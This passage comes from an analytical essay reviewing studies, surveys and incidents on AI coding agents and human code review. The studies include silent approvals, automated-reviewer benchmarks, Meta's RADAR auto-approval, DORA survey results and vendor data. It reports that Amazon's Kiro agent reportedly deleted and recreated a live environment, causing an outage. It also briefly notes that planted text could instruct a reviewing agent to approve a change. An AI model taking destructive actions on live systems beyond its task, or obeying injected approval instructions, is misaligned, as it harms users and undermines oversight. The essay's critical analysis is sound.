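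| A person approved it without a comment | 50% | About 50% | 50 | About 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer reviewed it | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The last row overlaps with the others because an automated reviewer and a person can both review the same pull request. He and colleagues call the second row "silent approvals".

The number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of time for detailed feedback, and the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

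The paper reports that the load per reviewer doubled, but this figure seems to be the total number of pull requests divided by the number of reviewers. The load rose about 1.6-fold if we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed.

A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it and found nothing wrong, or an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-made ones received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-made code without checking it.

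When delays peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. Delays fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through detailed review. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the cutoff for the slowest tenth was about 63 hours before delays rose, about 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026.

Human review hasn't declined this much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The share fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators,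 presumably people who run many agents at once.

### What reverts can't detect

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the study than at the beginning. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

They counted reverts but didn't link each one to the change it undid, so the count can't show whether AI-made changes were reverted more often than others. They also counted each revert under the developer who made it, who may not have written the faulty change.

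The researchers looked for faults that developers repaired in a new change by checking whether a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging. Authors did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-made pull requests than after others. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the most likely explanation is that they were busier. The test doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code, and it misses repairs by anyone else.

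Somebody must also notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer of its subtle faults, so the revert rate could stay flat while quality declines. The company's data don't include outages, and a revert count misses code that works but is badly designed.

### Newer and older repositories

Comparing the company's newer and older repositories provides some evidence on the amplifier claim. After adopting AI, developers opened 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

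Messier code in the older repositories would suggest that b2 is positive. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) heard a plausible reason when they interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Old programs often mix several generations of conventions, and AI tools can't easily tell which one to follow.

But the age of code is an imperfect measure of its quality. Much of the company's older code is in Ruby, while its newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, and agents may work better with the newer technology. He and his colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of code quality from that of the technology.

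Developers may also have moved some of their work from old repositories to new ones. The study counts each developer's pull requests separately in the two groups, so such a shift would look like a difference in the effect of AI. Suppose a developer opens ten pull requests a month in each group, and AI raises output by 28% in both, to 12.8. If the developer then moves an eighth of the work on old repositories to new ones, the counts become 11.2 and 14.4. These match the measured increases of 12% and 44%, although AI helped equally in both groups.

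Even without these problems, the result would support only the weaker version of the claim, that good projects gain more, because a 12% gain, or no gain, isn't harm. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the new code in the two groups of repositories.

The effect of adoption on output did not differ significantly with engineers' seniority. Adoption raised output by 27% among the most junior engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among the staff engineers above them. Managers gained the most, 86%, probably because they had been writing little code before.

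### What automated reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents as code reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from 98 popular open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the change merged, and people found the other half only afterwards. The researchers gave each agent the original pull request without mentioning a bug, and the agent ranked its findings by severity. A bug counted as caught if it was among the agent's top five findings.

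Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models, caught 71.9% of the bugs, taking about ten minutes and costing about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. If progress has continued at a similar pace, the best models of late 2026 catch even more.

Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and people had found only after merging, so an agent working alongside people could have prevented most of them. However, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

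The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. These figures largely reflect how the researchers built the sample. By definition, people caught every bug in the first half and none in the second, so the 50% isn't a general success rate for human reviewers. The 82.1% is all of the first half plus the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught.

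Yang and colleagues also tested four of the models on 800 bugs from two very large private repositories at one company, where performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. A reviewer could see 23% of these bugs from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to run the program or know how the rest of it worked. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

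They also did worse on larger changes. This is a drawback for reviewing agents' work, since the AI-made pull requests at He and colleagues' company were about 56% longer than others after allowing for author and month.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 produced about six findings and more than 1,000 words per review, and somebody has to decide which findings matter. The benchmark also leaves out comments about style and restructuring, so it can't show whether agents notice a duplicated routine. Among the bugs it includes, people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and agents were better at catching severe ones.

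### How often developers act on automated comments

In the 300 open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues examined, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each. They passed over about 73,000 suggestions from AI reviewers and about 11,000 from people.

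The adopted AI suggestions also increased code size and complexity more than the adopted human suggestions did. Developers may have adopted human suggestions more often partly because they find it harder to ignore a colleague than a program.

Other studies report higher rates, but they count different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined responses to CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews, counting cases where they only created an issue for later, and rejected 56.3%. They rejected 35.8% of its comments about functional defects because the comments were wrong. At the manufacturer Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which cites the Beko figure, points out that closing a comment thread doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

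Most of these data come from tools from 2025 or earlier. CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose over time, and the benchmark results suggest newer tools make fewer mistakes. Another common reason for rejection was that a comment was correct but didn't fit the project's habits, and better models won't necessarily fix that.

### Whether reviewing gets faster

An automated reviewer that writes comments for people gives them more to read, so it may not save time. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which experts who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and took just as long as before. They also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, apparently also from Beko, in which the average pull request took longer to close after the company introduced automated review.

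Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026, when the tools were much better. Of those who answered, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower, though METR's first trial showed that developers can misjudge their own speed. Developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. The survey suggests that AI comments haven't been enough to clear the queue, but it doesn't show that AI review is useless.

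### When software also approves

The review queue gets shorter if software can approve a change without waiting for a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system Meta uses to do this. In one year, the number of lines in the average human-submitted change at Meta roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of agents. The share of changes that people reviewed within a day was falling.

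A typical AI-written change goes through three stages before it can merge without human review:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law, and sources of changes without a good record.
2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause a failure in a live product. The threshold varies. Some trusted sources qualify if a change is in the safer half of all changes, while others must be in the safest fifth.
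3. A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find no sign of risk, such as a logic error or a substantial change to the program's structure.

A change that fails any stage goes to a person. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of all others and led to failures in live products at a fiftieth of the rate.

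These ratios are weak evidence of the quality of the automated review, because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. In an example from the paper, the changes that the risk model ranks as the riskiest 10% cause 60% of the failures. The other 90% cause 40%, so their failure rate is 13.5 times lower than that of the riskiest group, even before any review. A fair test would compare RADAR's changes with equally low-risk ones that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues don't report such a test, though they do state that their safety comparison isn't causal.

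The time savings have the same problem, since simple changes are quicker to review anyway. The paper reports that the median change closed "over 330%" faster than human-reviewed ones. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so this may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long. The time changes spent waiting for and in review was 35% lower, which is easier to interpret.

RADAR still shows that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of changes without a person approving each one, and without an obvious disaster. How much this relieves reviewers depends on how long they used to spend on those changes. If software reviews half of a team's pull requests, but these are the easy ones that took up a tenth of the reviewing time, the reviewers' load falls by only 10%. At He and colleagues' company, the pull requests that still received detailed human review were no faster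 in 2026 than before the rise in volume. Automated approval can therefore ease the bottleneck, but the changes that depend most on knowledge of the program will still wait for human reviewers until agents have that knowledge too.

### What poor code costs an automated reviewer

If messy code makes automated review more expensive, well-kept projects have another advantage when they adopt agents. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, tested this on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories in AIDev. Four agents reviewed each one and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers ran the whole procedure with three language models and recorded how many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, each run used. For each model they estimated

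log(tokens) = a + b·CodeHealth + c·log(lines changed) + language + repository

CodeHealth is the same 1-to-10 score used in *Echoes of AI*, calculated here for the files each pull request touched. For all three models, each extra point was associated with using fewer tokens, by between 3.5% and 6.1%. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, so reviewing and fixing the healthy one used about 22–35% fewer tokens. The reviewing agents took more steps in unhealthy code but didn't write more comments.

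When the researchers adjusted for file size, the association disappeared. They think poor code costs more partly because it tends to be in large files, which agents must read through. But large files may cost more to read whether or not their code is poor. In that case, cleaning up the code would save nothing unless it also shortened the file.

The researchers registered their main hypothesis in advance, though only after the reviewing agents had started running. As with *Echoes of AI*, one of the researchers works at the company that sells the metric.

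The effect is also small in money, since 30% of a $3 review with Opus 5 is 90 cents. The study doesn't estimate b2, because it has no human reviewers for comparison. Its result for repairs may matter more in practice. After the fifth agent had applied all the review comments, the median CodeHealth score was unchanged, so automated review and repair did not reduce the existing technical debt.

### Whether people should stop reviewing

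According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, require human review of every pull request.

Monperrus, who argues that agents can serve every goal of review, gives two further reasons to end mandatory human review. The first is that human approval of agent-written code offers false assurance, since people approve it because it looks right, the tests pass and a thorough check would take too long. The second is that agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find, while a human review costs as much as ever. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

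The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fit the first argument, although the reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully. The second argument is less convincing for now, because Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught in open-source projects, and agents did worse on private code. Yang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic review is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

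Agents may also share blind spots with the agents whose work they review. Monperrus suggests using several agents, perhaps built on different models, and requiring them to agree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three pooled reviews from different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three from the same model. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the pull request description. When one agent writes the code, the comment and the description, the same mistake may appear in all three. An attacker could also plant text that instructs the reviewing agent to approve a change, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

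On program design, Monperrus replies that reviewers mostly comment on superficial issues, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews protect a program's structure better. This is partly right, but someone still has to check each change against the design documents, and an agent can do that only if the team has written down the relevant design rule.

The most important objection is that people learn from reviewing. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes how teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to let a review agent run unattended. In the survey, 62% agreed that reviewing felt less like mentoring than it had before AI-written code, and 19% disagreed. A smaller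 share, 43%, agreed that review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

This function of review matters more when agents write the code. The students in Balepur and colleagues' trial understood their own programs less well when an agent had written them. If the author of a change hardly understands it and nobody else reads it, perhaps nobody on the team understands it. Monperrus answers that agents can explain any part of a program on demand. That may well be enough for someone who knows what to ask, but a developer who changes formatDate won't ask about a second date routine if they have no reason to suspect it exists. Nobody has yet measured how well teams understand their programs after a year or two without human review.

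Osmani says the answer depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A lone developer with no users has nobody to share knowledge with. Monperrus's exceptions are also based on risk, so the two disagree less than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests. But risk is hard to measure. Meta's model predicts failures in live products, and the second date routine would cause none for a year. Duplication is also not among the warning signs that Adams and colleagues list for the language model. A team that stops reading low-risk changes will need another way to notice this kind of damage, such as a regular review of the whole program.

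## What developers, vendors and maintainers report

The 2025 survey by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, popularised the word "amplifier" for AI's effect on organizations. DORA wrote that AI "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". Surveys reach private companies and cover matters such as burnout that repositories don't record, but they rely on what people believe about their own work. Companies that sell engineering tools publish measurements from millions of code changes, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Maintainers and companies have also described particular incidents in detail.

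### What DORA measured

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Of these, 90% used AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent workday. The report's summary says that 95% of respondents rely on AI, but that figure excludes those who don't use it. About 85% of all respondents rely on AI.

Few respondents to DORA's survey used agents much. When asked about "agent mode", meaning AI that works in the background and may change code without direct oversight, 61% said they never used it, and only 17% used it at least once a day. A separate question covered AI that makes broad changes across a program, so some of the 61% had probably used an agent while watching it work. But chatbots and autocomplete were the most common tools, so the survey is mostly evidence about those.

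DORA's score for AI adoption doesn't distinguish between kinds of tool either. It combines answers about how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. Someone who consults a chatbot all day can therefore score higher than someone who runs agents twice a week. Including trust also makes the results harder to interpret. A developer who works on tidy code may get better answers from AI and so trust it more. Good code would then raise the adoption score, even if AI did nothing to improve the code.

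### What went with AI use

DORA compared people with similar roles, workplaces and working practices but different adoption scores. Those with higher scores rated themselves as more effective, their code as better, and their teams, products and organisations as more successful. They also reported higher throughput and more delivery instability, but about the same friction and burnout.

The differences were small. DORA's estimates were all about 0.2 standard deviations or less. An effect of 0.2 means that someone whose adoption score is one standard deviation above average would typically be at about the 58th percentile on the outcome instead of the 50th. Instability had the second-largest estimate, after individual effectiveness, and throughput had one of the smaller ones. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

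The throughput result reversed DORA's 2024 finding that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. DORA suggests that people, tools and organisations have adapted since then. But Harvey also told TechTarget that DORA had measured the outcomes differently in 2025, which makes the two years hard to compare.

The delivery figures are rough because respondents chose them from a list of ranges. The most common answer for the share of changes that cause a failure was 8–16%, so a team whose failure rate rose from 9% to 15% would give the same answer before and after. Other outcomes are based on respondents' opinions. *DORA 2025* (2025), by RedMonk, which has Google as a client, asks whether developers are in a position to accurately judge the effectiveness of their team or product. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged even whether AI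 had made them faster or slower.

DORA found no sign that instability did less damage among people who used AI more. Instability was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, regardless of the level of AI use. DORA was testing the argument that instability is acceptable when a team works faster, because the team can also repair failures faster.

### Seven conditions that change the results

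These averages don't test the amplifier claim. The relevant evidence is a set of interactions, which show whether the link between AI adoption and an outcome depends on something else about the team. DORA started with 15 capabilities that might matter and kept seven:

| Capability | Outcomes that AI adoption improves more (or harms less) where the capability is stronger | Outcomes for which the reverse is true |
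|---|---|---|
| Clear company position on AI | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction, throughput (less certain) | – |
| Well-kept internal data | Organisational performance | – |
| Internal data that AI tools can read | Individual effectiveness, code quality | – |
| Frequent commits and rollbacks | Individual effectiveness, team performance | – |
| Working in small batches | Product performance, friction | Individual effectiveness |
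| Focus on users | Team performance | – |
| Good internal platform (shared tools for building and releasing software) | Organisational performance | Friction |

The result for user focus comes closest to supporting the full amplifier claim. Higher AI adoption was associated with a large decrease in team performance among teams with very little focus on users, and a small increase among teams with a strong focus on them. This doesn't test engineering quality, because a team can care deeply about its users and still have terrible code. For most of the other capabilities, the benefit of AI shrinks or disappears as the capability weakens, which supports only the weaker claim that good teams gain more.

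Small batches and good platforms are both signs of sound engineering, but one result for each contradicts the claim that AI helps more where engineering is sound. People working in small batches gained less individual effectiveness from AI, and AI adoption went with more friction in companies with good platforms. DORA explains the first result by saying that producing a lot of code at once makes people feel effective, and the second by saying that platforms restrict how people can use AI tools. Both explanations are plausible, but if DORA can explain results in either direction, the results are a weak test of its theory.

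DORA doesn't report that any of the seven capabilities weakened the link between AI adoption and delivery instability. Harvey (2025) later wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI often improves throughput but reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid". That is a reasonable guess, but the reported interactions between AI adoption and the capabilities don't support it.

The strength of the seven results is hard to judge because DORA's charts label them with phrases such as "small increase" instead of numbers. Each respondent received one of four versions of the survey, and only one version focused on these capabilities, so some tests may rely on little more than 1,000 people.

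Chance probably explains some, but not all, of the results in DORA's table. Fifteen capabilities and ten outcomes allow 150 tests, and with DORA's 89% intervals, about 16 of them would appear to show an effect by chance. The table contains 15 results. DORA tries to prevent false findings by assuming in advance that interactions are small, but with 1,000 respondents, this assumption would shrink a typical estimate by only about 1%. On the other hand, DORA may not have run all 150 tests, and it also checks whether an effect improves the model's predictions.

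DORA measured the capabilities at the same time as AI use, so the measurements don't describe a team's quality before it adopted AI. For example, AI can make changes larger, so a team's batch size may partly reflect its AI use.

The report's foreword describes a case that is easier to interpret, a generative AI pilot at Adidas, which has nearly 1,000 developers. Teams that could change their software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20–30%. Teams whose work depended closely on the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. The account mentions no harm to those teams, so it again fits the weaker claim. The example comes from a book the foreword's author co-wrote, which promotes AI coding.

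### DORA's estimate of financial returns

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), written with Google Cloud's consultants, turns the survey's findings into a financial model. Its main example is a company with 500 technical staff who each cost $176,000 a year. AI saves them 12.5% of their time, or an hour a day.

| Item in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $11.0 million |
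| Revenue from extra features | $1.0 million |
| Cost of extra downtime | −$0.3 million |
| Tools, training and infrastructure | −$5.1 million |
| Lost productivity while staff learn (15% for three months) | −$3.3 million |

The benefits, after subtracting the cost of downtime, are $11.6 million and the investment is $8.4 million, which gives a return of 39%. DORA describes the calculation as a high-uncertainty estimate meant to start a conversation. Modest changes to its assumptions give very different answers:

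| Change to the example | First-year return |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| DORA's cautious scenario (value × 0.8, costs × 1.5) | −26% |
| DORA's optimistic scenario (value × 1.2, costs × 0.8) | 109% |
| AI saves 10% of people's time | 13% |
| AI tools cost $856 per person per month | −13% |

The last row uses April 2026 spending on Claude Code at the company that He and colleagues studied. DORA's example allows only $330 per person per year. A company that spends so much on agents may also save more time, so the −13% isn't a forecast. But DORA's example assumes much lighter use of AI than at some companies today. With DORA's original costs, the example company breaks even if AI saves about 42 minutes a day.

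The model also includes DORA's "instability tax". The company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%, so failures rise from 2.5 a year to about 3.4. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. About a third of the increase in failures comes from the extra deployments and would occur even if the failure rate stayed at 5%. The failure rate would have to reach about 21% to cancel the entire first-year benefit. In this example, the time AI saves matters far more than the instability DORA warns about.

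The report repeats the claim that AI is an amplifier, but its model has no input for engineering quality. The model also covers only one year, and much of the cost of technical debt would come later. The report therefore offers a way to budget rather than new evidence.

Viktor Farcic, a host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, argues in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that agents imitate a team's tests as well as its code, so unreliable tests lead to more unreliable tests.

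### Later surveys

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people, and 45% said review capacity was the most common bottleneck in their work. This agrees with the longer waits that Chen and Stratton measured, but it also benefits the survey's sponsor, which sells code-review tools.

Atlassian, which makes Jira and other tools for software teams, published a survey in October 2026. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

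Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, whereas the threefold speedup typical in METR's May 2026 survey would save two thirds of the time on the same work. The two results can't both be typical of developers in general. The surveys asked different questions and probably reached quite different people.

Surprisingly, reported savings fell while the tools improved so much. Developers who have used AI for a long time may no longer remember how long the work took without it. They may also have started to count the time they spend checking its output. Or Atlassian may have surveyed a different mix of people in 2026. Harris (2026) reports in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* that friction elsewhere in developers' work needs attention too. Atlassian has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since it sells software for organising that work.

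### Measurements from tool vendors

A 2025 report by Faros AI, a company that sells software for analysing engineering work, reported that developers who used AI merged 98% more pull requests and that code review took 91% longer. Many articles credit these figures to DORA, but its survey didn't measure either of them.

Faros AI found that teams that used AI heavily had 98% more pull requests than teams that used it less. The heavy users may have had newer programs or more work that suited AI, so the 98% isn't an estimate of what AI would do for an average team. Chen and Stratton's study of firms found much smaller increases in both pull requests and review time. Faros AI's heavy users also completed only 21% more tasks, which fits other evidence that increases in pull requests lead to much smaller increases in completed work.

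Faros AI's *Ten takeaways from the Acceleration Whiplash report* describes a newer study from 2026, which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. The study compares the period when each organisation used AI least with the period when it used AI most. Throughput was higher in the period of most AI use, but so were bugs and incidents.

AI use has been rising almost everywhere, so the period of lowest use usually comes first, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the meantime. A company that doubled its customers between the two periods would probably have more incidents even if its code were just as good. An increase in the number of incidents also doesn't show that each change is more likely to cause one. Faros AI sells software that tracks the problems the study found, so it benefits if customers worry about them.

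CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code whenever a developer changes it. Its main 2026 report covers more than 28 million of these runs, called workflows. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams.

This looks like amplification, but it may partly reflect how CircleCI chose the top teams. If it ranked them by throughput at the end of the year, any team that happened to grow quickly would be near the top, however good its engineering was.

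CircleCI published newer figures in October 2026, based on more than 22 million workflows from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), describes early 2026 as a time of oversized changes and broken builds. Since then, success rates on main branches (the shared versions of programs) have recovered from a five-year low, and developers have been fixing broken main branches sooner. Better models or better habits could explain this. DORA would also expect such a recovery if instability is partly a temporary effect of adopting AI.

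Most teams still weren't releasing software faster. CircleCI reports that daily activity had risen by 40% since the first quarter on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, but by only 17% on main branches. Developers were apparently starting new work faster than they were finishing it. However, these figures count runs of automated tests, not features, and a failed run means that a test caught a fault before release. They are therefore weak evidence of how many faults reach users.

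### Cases from maintainers and companies

A well-documented case can show that a particular kind of harm occurs and how it came about, but not how common it is, because people rarely write about the weeks when nothing went wrong. It also can't show what would have happened without AI.

The curl project, which maintains an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text and that only about 5% had identified a real flaw. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had been genuine. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours.

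Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports. Later that year, he said that the worthless reports had largely stopped and people were using AI to find real flaws, but there were so many reports that handling them was still a heavy load.

The reports described flaws and weren't pull requests, but they created a similar problem because AI made them easy to write while people still had to check them. As the reports improved, checking them became more worthwhile, but people still had to do it. The same could happen to code review if better agents also submit more changes. A larger workload isn't necessarily bad, since curl's users are safer when its developers fix real flaws.

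In February 2026, GitHub responded to complaints from maintainers by letting projects turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators. These settings save maintainers time but also shut out newcomers who have written good code, and a project that relies on volunteers may need those newcomers later.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its quality controls after AI more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month. The company changed its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to undo releases. This is Spotify's own account and doesn't concern a particular failure, but it shows that a large company thought its controls needed work to cope with the extra volume.

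An outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to decide whether AI caused a failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. According to employees, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected a single service in one region, and that it had since required peer review for access to live systems.

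The two accounts are compatible. If the agent deleted the environment and the permissions allowed it to, either a more cautious agent or stricter permissions would have prevented the outage. The amplifier claim predicts this kind of failure when a company gives agents access to systems with weak controls. But the outage involved an agent acting on a live system, not faulty code that got through review, so it is poor evidence about the quality of agents' code. To judge whether agents make such outages more likely, we would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions make similar mistakes by hand.
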